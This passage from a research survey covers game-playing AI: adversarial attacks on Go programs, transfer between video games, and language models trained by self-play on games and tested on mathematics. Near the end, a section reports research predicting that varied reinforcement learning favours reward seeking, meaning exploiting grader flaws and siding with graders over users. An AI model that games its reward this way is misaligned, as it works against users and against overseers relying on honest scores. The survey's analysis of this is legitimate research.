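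A second test used the same board and network but gave each player their own heaps. The best policy is then to take one counter at a time, so parity doesn't matter. The agent learned this within ten training rounds. That fits the parity explanation, but the new game is also easier in other ways, since the same simple move is always right.

Zhou and Riis mainly tested one type of network, which read the heaps in order even though the order does not matter. A better-suited network might learn larger boards. Their results show that this training setup has serious difficulty beyond seven heaps, but they do not establish that limit for all self-play agents.

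In Go, the missing data seem more important. The passing adversary used a network much like KataGo's, but one that had trained on the strange games that the trick produces. Near the end of those games, it typically mispredicted the final score by about 2 points, compared with about 220 for KataGo. A network of this kind can therefore judge such positions if it has seen enough of them.

More training data did not teach KataGo the general principle. Even after training on many rings, it could still lose to rings of slightly different shapes, whereas amateurs can learn the principle from a few examples. The remaining weakness therefore probably comes from both the training positions and how the network generalises from them. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, mainly because their vision transformer was also vulnerable, which makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause.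 They did not train a comparable Go program without self-play, so this remains a hypothesis.

They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or against a varied population of opponents like AlphaStar's league. Compute is an obstacle to the first approach, because finding the attacks in their nine-round arms race took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them.

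## Agents trained on many games and tested on new ones

An agent can still use its existing network when the background is recoloured or the opponent is hostile. In a different game, the network often cannot run at all, as with the Big 2 agent, which has a fixed list of plays. Researchers had to build agents that could run in more than one game before they could test whether skill carries over between games.

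### Why an agent for one game does not fit another

At each step, OpenAI Five took as input about 16,000 values, such as the health and position of each hero, rather than the image on the screen. It chose among actions such as casting a particular spell on a particular unit. Most of these inputs and actions have no counterpart in chess or in a racing game.

Changes to Dota 2 itself also caused trouble. Over ten months of training, new versions of the game appeared, and the developers added observations and enlarged the network. To avoid starting again each time, they used a method they called surgery, which copies the trained weights into a network of a different shape that at first plays exactly as the old one did. Suppose one unit of the network computes 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂, and the developers add a third input. If the unit now computes

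0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0x₃

its output stays the same, and further training can move the zero to a useful value. OpenAI's Dota 2 paper reports more than twenty such operations.

Surgery preserved what the agent had learned, but it may also have limited how well the agent played. The developers later trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game, and after two months it won over 98% of its games against the original. The new agent also used settings that the team had spent ten months finding, so surgery may explain only part of the difference. The method relies on most of the game staying the same, and it offers no way to match Dota's inputs to those of an unrelated game.

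The interface matters within a single game too. DeepMind's early AlphaStar agents received information about every visible unit on the map at once, whereas a person sees only what is under the camera. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move the camera itself. This version became almost as strong on DeepMind's internal ratings, but a prototype trained for seven days lost a live match to the professional player MaNa. The final AlphaStar was also limited to 22 actions in any five seconds, so that it could not win by speed alone.

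### Millions of tasks in one simulator

DeepMind avoided mismatched interfaces by generating all its games in one simulator. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a 3D world in which a program creates the terrain, the objects, the other players and the goals. The agent always has the same kind of camera and the same controls.

A goal in XLand is a condition that the program can check, such as "the purple sphere is near the yellow pyramid" or "I can see my opponent and my opponent cannot see me". The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In a 1,000-step episode, an agent that brings the sphere to the pyramid at step 300 and leaves it there collects about 700. The designers can join conditions with "and" and "or", so a few simple relations produce a huge number of goals without anyone choosing reward weights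 for gold or towers.

The agent also receives a description of the goal as part of its observation, so a single policy can pursue different goals. When the reward function changes, the policy receives a new description as input. This works only for goals that the description language can express.

The final agents had trained by reinforcement learning on about 3.4 million tasks, without human recordings. They earned some reward on every generated test task except a few that people also found impossible. This is weak evidence of skill, since an agent can meet a condition briefly by luck. The agents also played games that people had written by hand and kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. With about 30 minutes of further training, they learned some difficult new tasks on which agents trained from scratch made no progress.

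AdA, which DeepMind described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), added rules that the agent has to discover. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touch, and the agent may have to find out which two by trying. It gets several attempts at the same task and remembers the earlier ones, while its weights stay fixed. Because training rewarded results over all attempts, the agent learned to experiment in early attempts and apply its findings in later ones. On hand-written tasks it had not trained on, AdA improved over a few attempts at roughly the pace of human players.

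XLand varied the layouts, goals and other players, and AdA varied the rules as well. Both kept the controls and the form of the observations the same. Their results are good evidence that reinforcement learning on enough varied tasks can produce skill on new tasks of the same family, but neither agent could connect to a commercial game.

### Learning from recorded play

Most commercial games do not provide a reward signal to outside programs, and they run too slowly for billions of practice steps. Recent agents therefore take the screen as input and act through a keyboard and mouse, as people do, and they learn much of their skill from recordings. They can combine imitation and reinforcement learning with general knowledge from pretraining on text, pictures or video.

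*Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent from ByteDance built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that processes both pictures and text. Its three basic actions are moving the mouse, clicking a mouse button and pressing keys. Most of its game training consisted of imitating more than 20,000 hours of recorded play. The players said their thoughts aloud as they played, and the developers transcribed the speech so that the agent could learn when to stop and reason.

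An agent that learns by copying recorded actions can score well in training by always repeating the previous action, because the player does the same in more than 90% of steps. The developers therefore gave each change of action full weight and halved the weight of each further repetition. If a player holds the forward key for four steps, those steps have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

According to its developers, Game-TARS played 3D web games it had not trained on almost as well as people new to them. In Minecraft, it succeeded about twice as often as the previous best agent. With less than 10 billion tokens of training data, its general controls gave it no advantage over agents with more specialised actions. They helped with more data because they allowed the developers to pool recordings from many games. Reinforcement learning played a smaller part, mainly in refining when the agent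 should think.

SIMA 2, from Google DeepMind, combines all three kinds of training. Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) built it on the language model Gemini, trained it on recordings of people carrying out instructions, and added reinforcement learning. It followed instructions better than its predecessor in games it had not trained on, including the survival game ASKA. In another experiment, Gemini proposed tasks in a new environment and scored the agent's attempts, and SIMA 2 improved by training on its own experience. Using Gemini's scores as the reward removes the need to write one by hand, but its scores can be wrong in the ways described earlier. The agent is also no longer playing an unseen game, because it has trained in that environment.

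GameWAM (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns without reinforcement, from recordings of human Minecraft players and scripted sequences for menus such as the crafting table. During training, it learns to predict both the player's next actions and the images that will follow. Without the image predictions, its average success rate on a set of Minecraft tasks fell from 50.7% to 35.7%.

They then connected the finished agent to VoxeLibre, a separate game in which players also dig and place blocks, and gave it 20 attempts at each of six tasks. It succeeded in 71 of the 120 attempts with no further training. It cut down a tree in 85% of attempts, placed a block in 80%, mined stone in 70%, killed a zombie in 60% and mined iron ore in 50%, but killed a cow in only 10%.

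This is real transfer, but between two similar games. The researchers translated VoxeLibre's controls into those the agent knew, and they left out menus because these differ too much. They give no VoxeLibre score for an untrained agent and no Minecraft score for GameWAM on the same six tasks, so the result does not show how much skill the agent lost in the transfer.

Guo and colleagues also compared agents on more than 800 Minecraft tasks. GameWAM, which was not trained on other games for this test, averaged 46.6%, and Game-TARS averaged 42.5%. Game-TARS's own developers reported its figure, so the test conditions may differ, but the comparison provides no evidence that an agent must practice many games to play one well.

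### Which training helped on unseen games

In *IPR-1*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these contributions. They collected about four minutes of human play from each of more than 1,000 games, most of them old console titles. The same button can tilt the camera in one game and move the character in another, so they trained a network to sort actions by their visible effects, such as a jump, into 256 codes. The agent chooses a code, and a lookup table for each game converts it into button presses.

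IPR-1 begins with a pretrained vision-language model and learns from recordings to produce these codes. A second network, the world model, learns to predict what follows each code and how much reward it will bring. The agent then proposes several sequences of codes, the world model estimates their returns, and reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to produce the sequences with higher estimates. Much of the agent's practice therefore uses predicted outcomes.

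The researchers compared versions of the agent on 20 games that none of them had trained on. They tested how long each version survived, how widely it explored and how well it pursued the game's own goal. Higher scores are better, and each column has its own scale.

| Training added to the pretrained model | Survival | Exploration | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 2.14 | 0.89 |
| Imitation | 0.63 | 1.88 | 0.87 |
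| Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 1.78 | 1.22 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.55 | 1.84 | 0.79 |
| IPR-1, with the world model | 0.76 | 2.77 | 1.34 |

Reinforcement learning improved survival and goal scores on unseen games, but the gain disappeared when the agent was first trained by imitation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the recordings, and say that training on them overwrote useful knowledge in the pretrained model. The result therefore does not show that imitation fails in general, and IPR-1 itself needs recordings to learn its codes. Twenty games without error estimates are also weak evidence for small differences in scores.

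On a larger held-out set, IPR-1's scores rose as the number of training games increased, with the largest gains early on. Training on games with different camera angles, genres or cause-and-effect structures tended to improve play on the test games, but training on games with different physics, or controls of a different complexity, often made it worse. Researchers call this negative transfer. For example, an agent that has learned how far a character drifts after a jump will misjudge jumps in a game where characters stop immediately.

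This comparison comes closer than most to separating the transfer factors because it groups games by what they share. But real games that differ in physics usually differ in other ways too, and the categories are coarse.

### Appearance, controls and rules

Luo and colleagues distinguish three abilities an agent may need in an unseen game: recognising things that look different, using controls that respond differently, and reasoning about rules that have changed. The tests above all use unseen games, but they differ in which of these abilities they measure.

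| Test | Appearance | Controls | Rules and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand | New layouts, same graphics | Unchanged | New goals, stated to the agent |
| AdA | New layouts, same graphics | Unchanged | New rules, some hidden |
| SIMA 2 in ASKA | New | Keyboard and mouse, some new key functions | New, with instructions in words |
| IPR-1 | New | A lookup table translates them | Mixed |
| GameWAM in VoxeLibre | New | The researchers translate them | Similar |

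Games called "unseen" may also have influenced an agent's training. The original SIMA did not imitate play from its test games, but its developers had adjusted its image-processing networks on footage from some of them. Luo and colleagues point out that Goat Simulator 3 was left out of both the imitation data and this footage, which makes it the cleanest test. Language models may have read about a game before being tested on it. SpireBench, a test based on the card game Slay the Spire, replaces every game term with an invented one. Models do worse under the new names, so part of their skill came from what they had read about the game.

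Skill with the controls seems to transfer more easily than knowledge of a particular world. Luo and colleagues summarise 120 training configurations that varied in the amount of recorded play, the number of different worlds and the size of the model. Early in training, agents improved across all kinds of worlds, apparently because they were learning to handle the interface. Later, they improved only in the training worlds and related ones. Training on a greater variety of worlds helped in related worlds but made little difference in distant ones.

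Reinforcement learning can greatly improve an agent's performance in a familiar game. After training on recorded play, an agent called Gamer completed 34.4% and 47.9% of the milestones in two side quests of Honkai: Star Rail. Those figures rose to 80.0% and 83.6% after further imitation and then reinforcement learning in the same game. Although the quests were new to the agent, the controls, the graphics and most of the rules were familiar.

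### Thousands of unfamiliar games

In *PlaySuite*, Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with public weights on 5,734 small independent games, without giving the models any practice. The games vary in appearance, controls and rules all at once. Each model received the current picture, the game's title and genre, and any instructions from the developer, and responded with keyboard and mouse actions.

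These games have no common score, so another model rated the agent's progress in a video of each attempt from 0 to 4. A rating of 1 means the agent visibly controlled the game, and a 2 means it also raised the score or reached a new area. In a check on 60 videos, the model's rating was within one level of a human rater's in 90.4% of comparisons, compared with 93.0% between two human raters.

The 5,630 games from the website itch.io were harder than the 104 from a programming contest. On the itch.io games, the best model without a record of its earlier moves averaged 0.84 and reached at least level 2 in 19.5% of attempts. With a record of the last three moves, a different model did best, averaging 1.02. On the contest games, the best averages were 1.26 without the record and 1.37 with it.

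In one recorded attempt, the model Gemma 3 read that the arrow keys moved its character but kept pressing "d", even though nothing happened. It also misjudged which side of the screen a coin was on. Varghese and colleagues found similar misreadings, missed clicks and endless repetition in other games.

### Is general game playing out of reach?

Such results support an argument that general game playing remains out of reach. On this view, the famous game agents became strong through enormous amounts of practice at one game, with a reward and an interface that people had prepared. Nobody has built a system that can open an arbitrary new video game and play it as well as a person who has played it for an afternoon. Agents that can connect to many games play most of them poorly, and the best single-game agents cannot connect to other games.

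PlaySuite is weaker support for this view than it looks. It includes no proprietary models, and the largest model it tested has about 30 billion parameters. The low scores come from small public models without training, so they don't show what the strongest models could do.

The best counter-evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules, the goal and what each action does. The score measures how few actions a model needs compared with people. In the results Luo and colleagues collected, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra 62.71% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.31%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 81.17%, but that figure comes from an earlier checkpoint. The best result at an unchanged setting is 79.26%.

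These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. With a second setup that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 54.82% to 99.95% at the same level of reasoning effort, and Claude Fable 5.2's rose from 79.26% to 97.72%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It used its own compact notation to write down the rules it inferred, then used those rules to plan.

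Learning unfamiliar rules is therefore no longer a barrier for the strongest models, at least in small games that wait for the player. Games that keep running while the model thinks are still much harder. On 100 generated minigames at their highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra passed 75.0% when the game paused for it to think and 9.0% when the game did not pause. The minigames were the same in both conditions, so the drop comes from timing rather than a failure to understand the games.

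Smaller agents that imitate play can lose less performance when games don't pause for them. Across four benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell by 34.5 points to 17.6 when the games ran without pausing. An early 8-billion-parameter version of Gamer, trained on recorded play, fell by 4.4 points to 29.5. Specialists also keep an advantage in fast games. Agents trained by reinforcement learning on individual Atari games still beat general vision-language models in 14 of 16 games, even though the test pauses for the vision-language models.

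Training on other games can narrow the gap. In Game2Player, AI agents turned 568 web games into training environments and played them. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on 307 hours of that play raised its average progress on a separate set of browser games from 30.0% to 53.1%. A single human novice reached 64.1% on that set. As with GameWAM, the new games resembled the training games, since all of them ran in a browser.

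### Getting better by playing again

A person who plays a new game badly usually plays it better by the tenth time. AdA could also improve with repeated attempts at new games within XLand, because its training had rewarded that improvement. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether language models can improve this way at Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game.

In the original version of the test, EBR-bench, a model played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times. It had the rules and could keep notes, and only the last fifth of its games counted. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found no improvement with repetition. Models stayed far below an experienced player who completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

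Part of the reason was a tactical weakness that practice did not fix. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck is empty. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round and could play around 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 per round and played fewer than 8 rounds a day, compared with about 5 for random play. The models also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck can double the highest possible score. A guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

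Newer models have beaten the July result. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's current page, reports that since GPT-6 Astra the leading models have scored above the median human on average and occasionally matched the best human. To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch now compares each model's results when it has ten playthroughs with its results when it has only two. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

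GPT-6 Astra's first results relied on a card that let it bypass much of the game's travel and fatigue. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI considers it legitimate but banned the card because the test was meant to measure broader skill. Astra's published score comes from games played without the card.

In EBR-bench, the model's weights stay fixed and it learns through notes and summaries of earlier play, so its learning depends on what it writes down and how the software shortens its history. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three more objectives, when the software summarised its history more often. The setup may have caused some of the failure in July, although the models that have scored higher since then also take better notes.

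## Language models trained on games and tested on reasoning

A language model reads and answers both board games and algebra problems in text, so it can switch between them without new inputs or controls, which most game agents cannot do. Researchers have used this ability to test whether skill from games carries over to mathematics and other reasoning tasks.

### One model in both seats

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on three small text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn Poker, each player holds one of three cards and decides whether to bet a chip. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade resources they value differently.

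The same model plays both sides. On each turn it receives the state of the game and its role, then writes out its reasoning and a move. The reward is +1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss, as in AlphaZero, and applies to everything the model wrote, including the reasoning. The reasoning gets no separate score, and training includes no problems from the tests.

The two seats are often unequal. The first player at tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good play. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the results, called a baseline, for each game and each role:

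new baseline = 0.95 × old baseline + 0.05 × result

advantage = result − new baseline

The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces what the model wrote. If the first player's results average 0.4 and the second player's average −0.4, a win has an advantage of about 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. A draw counts slightly against the first player and slightly in favour of the second.

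When Liu and colleagues removed the baseline, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and it gave bare answers such as "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150 of training. With the baseline, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the scores rose.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates. Without a baseline, training reinforces much of what the first player writes just because moving first wins more often. Most of the text is reasoning, so most of the noise affects the reasoning, and a model may still win some simple games without reasoning.

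### SPIRAL's results

Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, a set of graduate-level science questions and a broad test of academic subjects. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
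|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two had already received further training and gained 2.0 and 1.4 points.

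Most of the improvement came from training on a single game. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4 after training on Kuhn Poker alone, and adding the other two games raised its score by only another 1.1 points.

Self-play also worked better than training against fixed opponents. Models that played against an opponent making random moves collapsed. Those that played against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite improved and then levelled off, while their win rate against it rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate as exploitation of a fixed opponent's weaknesses, but it could also reflect ordinary learning.

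### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin et al., 2026) argues that a reward for winning teaches habits useful only in the game. A poker player can win by remembering that a king beats a queen or by listing the possible cases and comparing their expected values. Only the second method is useful in mathematics, but a win by either method earns the same reward of +1. The paper also argues that because a game's rules stay fixed, a model can win with the same shallow routine every turn, whereas each step of a mathematics problem changes what remains to be solved.

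Stratagem uses the same three games and adds two scores from GPT-4, which reads a sample of the games:

new advantage = φ × SPIRAL's advantage + 0.2 × ψ

The first score, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the reasoning is. It combines abstract wording, clear structure and the use of general principles. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays coherent from turn to turn.

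The first score multiplies the advantage for losses as well as wins, so it rewards abstract reasoning only if the model wins often enough. If a win has an advantage of 0.6 and a loss −1.4, a model that reasons abstractly gets those amounts in full, while one that relies entirely on game-specific rules gets 0 either way. The second score applies whether the model wins or loses. A game won with φ at 0 and ψ at −1 has an advantage of −0.2, so training discourages the winning play.

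Stratagem raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 20%, and on the 2025 AIME from 3.3% to 13.3%. The model's score on a set of programming problems rose by about 10 points to 77.9%. Removing ψ lowered the 2024 AIME score by 6.7 points. Five human experts also rated Stratagem's reasoning in games as more abstract and more progressive than SPIRAL's.

The AIME gains are less impressive when counted in questions, since each edition has 30 and an increase of ten points is three more correct answers. The comparison with SPIRAL is also uncertain. Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL with its official code and got 45% on the AMC, another competition, where Stratagem scored 60%. Liu and colleagues had reported 61.6% for SPIRAL on the AMC, averaged over 32 attempts per question. On the eight tests that both teams used, SPIRAL's original scores are higher than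 Stratagem's on six, equal on one and 0.3 points lower on one. The rerun is the fairer comparison because it used the same setup as Stratagem's, but the two SPIRAL results on the AMC differ by as much as Stratagem's lead.

Stratagem's reward is also shaped, because it includes added scores from a language model judge. Ratings from Claude and Gemini mostly matched GPT-4's, which suggests that the ratings capture something recognisable. However, a model could still learn to sound abstract without reasoning any better.

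### More games and a stronger teacher

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether training on more games would help. They had one language model describe new games and another write the code. The programs that assign rewards and hide private information stay fixed, so a faulty new game cannot reward anything other than winning. A model from a different family then programs each game again from its description, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different results. This produced 26 new games, which with SPIRAL's three make 29 game families. Changes to the rules, size and text presentation expand these into hundreds of variants.

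Training has two stages. In the first, called distillation, the large model Qwen3-32B plays the games against itself, and the smaller model learns to imitate its reasoning and moves. In the second, the smaller model plays against itself.

SPIRAL's baseline works poorly with hundreds of variants because the model plays each one only a few times. GameSmith plays each sampled variant five times in a row and combines two estimates of the expected result. For each game, one estimate is the average result of the other four, and the other is a prediction from the variant's rules, its size and the player's seat, based on earlier training. The two have equal weight in the main runs, so an average of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.1 give a baseline of 0.3. A further term adjusts for how good the current position is.

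Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, logic, and tasks such as keeping track of shuffled objects. They compared several kinds of distillation, using the same teacher and the same amount of text for each.

| Training | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | |
| Teacher's moves without the reasoning | 28.8 | −16.7 |
| Teacher on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | +15.1 |
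| Teacher on problems that are not games | 60.8 | +15.3 |
| Teacher on GameSmith's games | 62.5 | +17.0 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 | +19.4 |

### How much of the gain comes from games

Imitating the teacher on problems that are not games accounts for 15.3 points of the 19.4-point total gain, or 79%. Switching to GameSmith's games adds 1.7 points, and self-play adds 2.4. By this count, about a fifth of the improvement depends on games, and the rest comes from imitating a larger model's written reasoning on almost any suitable problem.

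How valuable the games appear depends on the problems they are compared with, and poorer problems would have made them look more valuable. The problems outside games came from eight datasets with known answers, and 43% of them were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues kept only solutions with the right answer. Training on the synthesised games, which needed no known answers, still produced a mathematics score of 45.7, compared with 40.6 for the other problems. Li and colleagues note that many of the new betting and trading games involve arithmetic, such as adding up the value of a hand, which may explain this result.

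The same calculation attributes about 70% of the gain to the teacher for Qwen3-8B-Base and 68% for GLM-4-9B-0414. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 is an exception. It reached 53.7 with the non-game problems but only 47.9 with GameSmith's games, and training on SPIRAL's games made it slightly worse.

The gain from self-play depends on the baseline as well as the games. With SPIRAL's baseline, self-play on GameSmith's games added only 0.2 points for Qwen3-4B-Base. On SPIRAL's own games, it added 1.9 points after distillation, whereas Liu and colleagues found a gain of 10.5 points starting from the untrained model. These figures are not exactly comparable because the two teams used different benchmarks. Still, the difference suggests that a model gains less from self-play when it has already learned much of the same reasoning by imitating a teacher.

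A wider variety of games seems to help. With the number of recorded games held constant, the average score after distillation rose from 59.1 with four game families to 63.5 with 23. Adding recordings beyond about 1,000 games helped little.

### Weak transfer to other games and tasks

Training on one interactive task often does little for another. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on one of four games and tested it on all four. The games include FrozenLake, where the player crosses ice without falling into holes, Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes into place, and 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles together. The scores are average returns multiplied by 100.

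| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No game | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

Training on one game improved 11 of the 12 scores on other games, but outside FrozenLake the gains averaged only 4.4 points. Training on FrozenLake made the model worse at 2048. Meng and colleagues suggest that it had learned cautious local moves, whereas 2048 requires reorganising the whole board.

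In another test on single-step visual puzzles, training on varied perception tasks improved performance in every other category, but training on geometry lowered the score on logic-like combinatorial puzzles by 3.4 points. Meng and colleagues think the geometry tasks taught the model to read off an answer instead of working through steps.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found a similar pattern with text agents. They used five environments, including a shopping website, a search tool, a household simulation and a game about crafting Minecraft items. On average, training a 7-billion-parameter model on one environment raised its score there by 41 points, but raised its scores on the other four by only 3.4.

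The largest drop came after training on BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent moves around and handles objects. The model's score on the shopping site fell from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on the list. Their explanation is incomplete, because the same training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on the site from 15.30 to 28.36.

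Transfer was better when tasks shared a skill. After training with the search tool, the larger model gained 18.5 points on the shopping site because it had learned to write shorter, more specific searches. But tasks don't have to look alike for training to transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that training on Sokoban helped agents more in SciWorld, a simulation of simple science tasks, than training in a more realistic simulated household did. It also reports that having the model reason step by step during training was important for preserving its skill on other tasks.

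These results are consistent with SPIRAL's. A mathematics test requires an answer in a familiar form, with no new controls to learn and no sequence of observations to interpret. Xi and colleagues' agents had to learn which commands each environment accepts, and the household simulation returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command. A model may therefore learn to reason more carefully from a game and improve at mathematics, but still fail in an environment whose commands it has not learned.

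### What else could explain the gains

The model may have been able to solve many of the mathematics problems before it played any games. On this explanation, training teaches it to use a skill it learned from text, such as considering cases one at a time. The small gains for models with further training fit this explanation well, as do the results of a third method. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on written explanations of moves by game-playing programs. This raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 24.1 to 36.6. Qwen3-8B, which has a mode for reasoning at length before answering, improved only from 74.9 to 75.0 with that mode on. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve either.

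Molfetta and colleagues also replaced the strong game-playing program with a weaker teacher that follows simple, fixed rules. Qwen3-4B-Base still reached 33.9, a gain of 9.8 points compared with 12.5 under the stronger teacher, so expert strategy can explain only a small part of the improvement.

Liu and colleagues offer more direct evidence that reasoning patterns carry over from games to mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to identify these patterns in the model's games and mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which is consistent with the model using them only where they are relevant. The same patterns appear in both places, but this does not show that training on games created them. A stronger test would give the model many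 attempts at each problem before game training, then check whether the trained model solves any that it never solved before.

If the model already had the skill, training on games may still have been useful. A model that can consider cases but rarely does so will give wrong answers, and training it to do so reliably is an improvement. In that case, however, games could not be expected to teach a model reasoning that its earlier training left out.

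Another possibility is that models learn to present their answers properly. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a player choosing random legal moves won 24.5%. After training only on tic-tac-toe, its win rate in Pig Dice, a dice game outside the training set, rose from 0.2% to 97.6%. The model probably improved more by learning to make valid moves than by learning to play the dice game.

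Mathematics scores also depend on the test setup. Liu and colleagues' scores for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base on six mathematics benchmarks average 32.4, whereas Molfetta and colleagues measured 24.1 for the same model on the same benchmarks. The 8.3-point difference arose without any game training and is nearly as large as SPIRAL's gain.

Learning the answer format cannot explain all of the gains. Imitating expert games should teach a similar format, but it raised SPIRAL's average by 5.7 points, compared with 10.5 for self-play. If imitation taught the format fully and did no harm, format could account for at most about half of the self-play gain. The SPIRAL model whose reasoning collapsed still put its answers in the right place but did much worse at mathematics. GameSmith's control without reasoning, which scored 28.8, also suggests that format is not the full explanation, but it is an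 imperfect test because it taught the model to answer without thinking.

The benchmarks may also resemble the training games. Six of GameSmith's 13 benchmarks test logical deduction or keeping track of positions and objects, which are skills the games train directly. Those six account for 10.9 of the 17.0 points gained through distillation, the five mathematics benchmarks for 5.1, and the two knowledge benchmarks for 1.0. The average therefore overstates how far the skill transferred, though similarity to the games is a weaker explanation for the mathematics gain. Some test problems may have appeared in the models' original training text, but that would also affect their scores before game training. Game training could add to the effect only by helping a model use what it had memorised.

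### What varied training favours

GameSmith's results suggest that training on a variety of games encourages habits that work in many of them. If a habit helps in only one of the 29 game families, training reinforces it in about one game in 29, but a habit that helps in every family can be reinforced in every game. One such habit is considering the opponent's possible replies. Another is working out what the grader rewards and aiming for that, which researchers call reward seeking.

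Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward seeking. *Physics of RL* made a similar prediction using a simpler model, in which enough variety lets reward seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

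In a game that rewards only winning, a model that seeks reward plays the same way as one that tries to win. Their behavior differs when the reward has a flaw, as it would if Stratagem's judge gave high scores to abstract but empty language. A reward-seeking model would have reason to exploit that flaw, but a model that had learned to reason carefully would have no particular reason to.

The evidence from trained models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that teaches a model that its grader and someone else, such as its users, want different things, and found that models sided with the grader more after further reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

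## From games to robots and scientific problems

Robots and scientific problems have different inputs and controls from the games that agents learn to play. Developers who applied game-playing methods to them have therefore reused the training method but used a new simulator, a new reward and new weights.

### A robot hand trained with OpenAI Five's software

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. They used Rapid, the training software of OpenAI Five, "without any modifications", but trained a new policy that chooses joint angles based on the positions of the fingertips and the block.

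If d is the angle between the block's current orientation and the requested one, the reward at each step is

d before the step − d after the step

The hand also gets a reward of 5 for reaching the target and −20 for dropping the block. The angle reward has the form of a potential-based bonus with potential −d and γ = 1, so rocking the block back and forth gives no net reward.

Training a real hand this way would take far too long. In simulation, 384 machines produced about two years of experience per hour. But the simulator had flaws its builders knew about. It turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand pulls them with tendons, and it treated soft contacts as rigid. Roboticists call such differences the reality gap. A policy can come to depend on a simulator's errors, as the Doom agent came to depend on errors in its learned model of the game.

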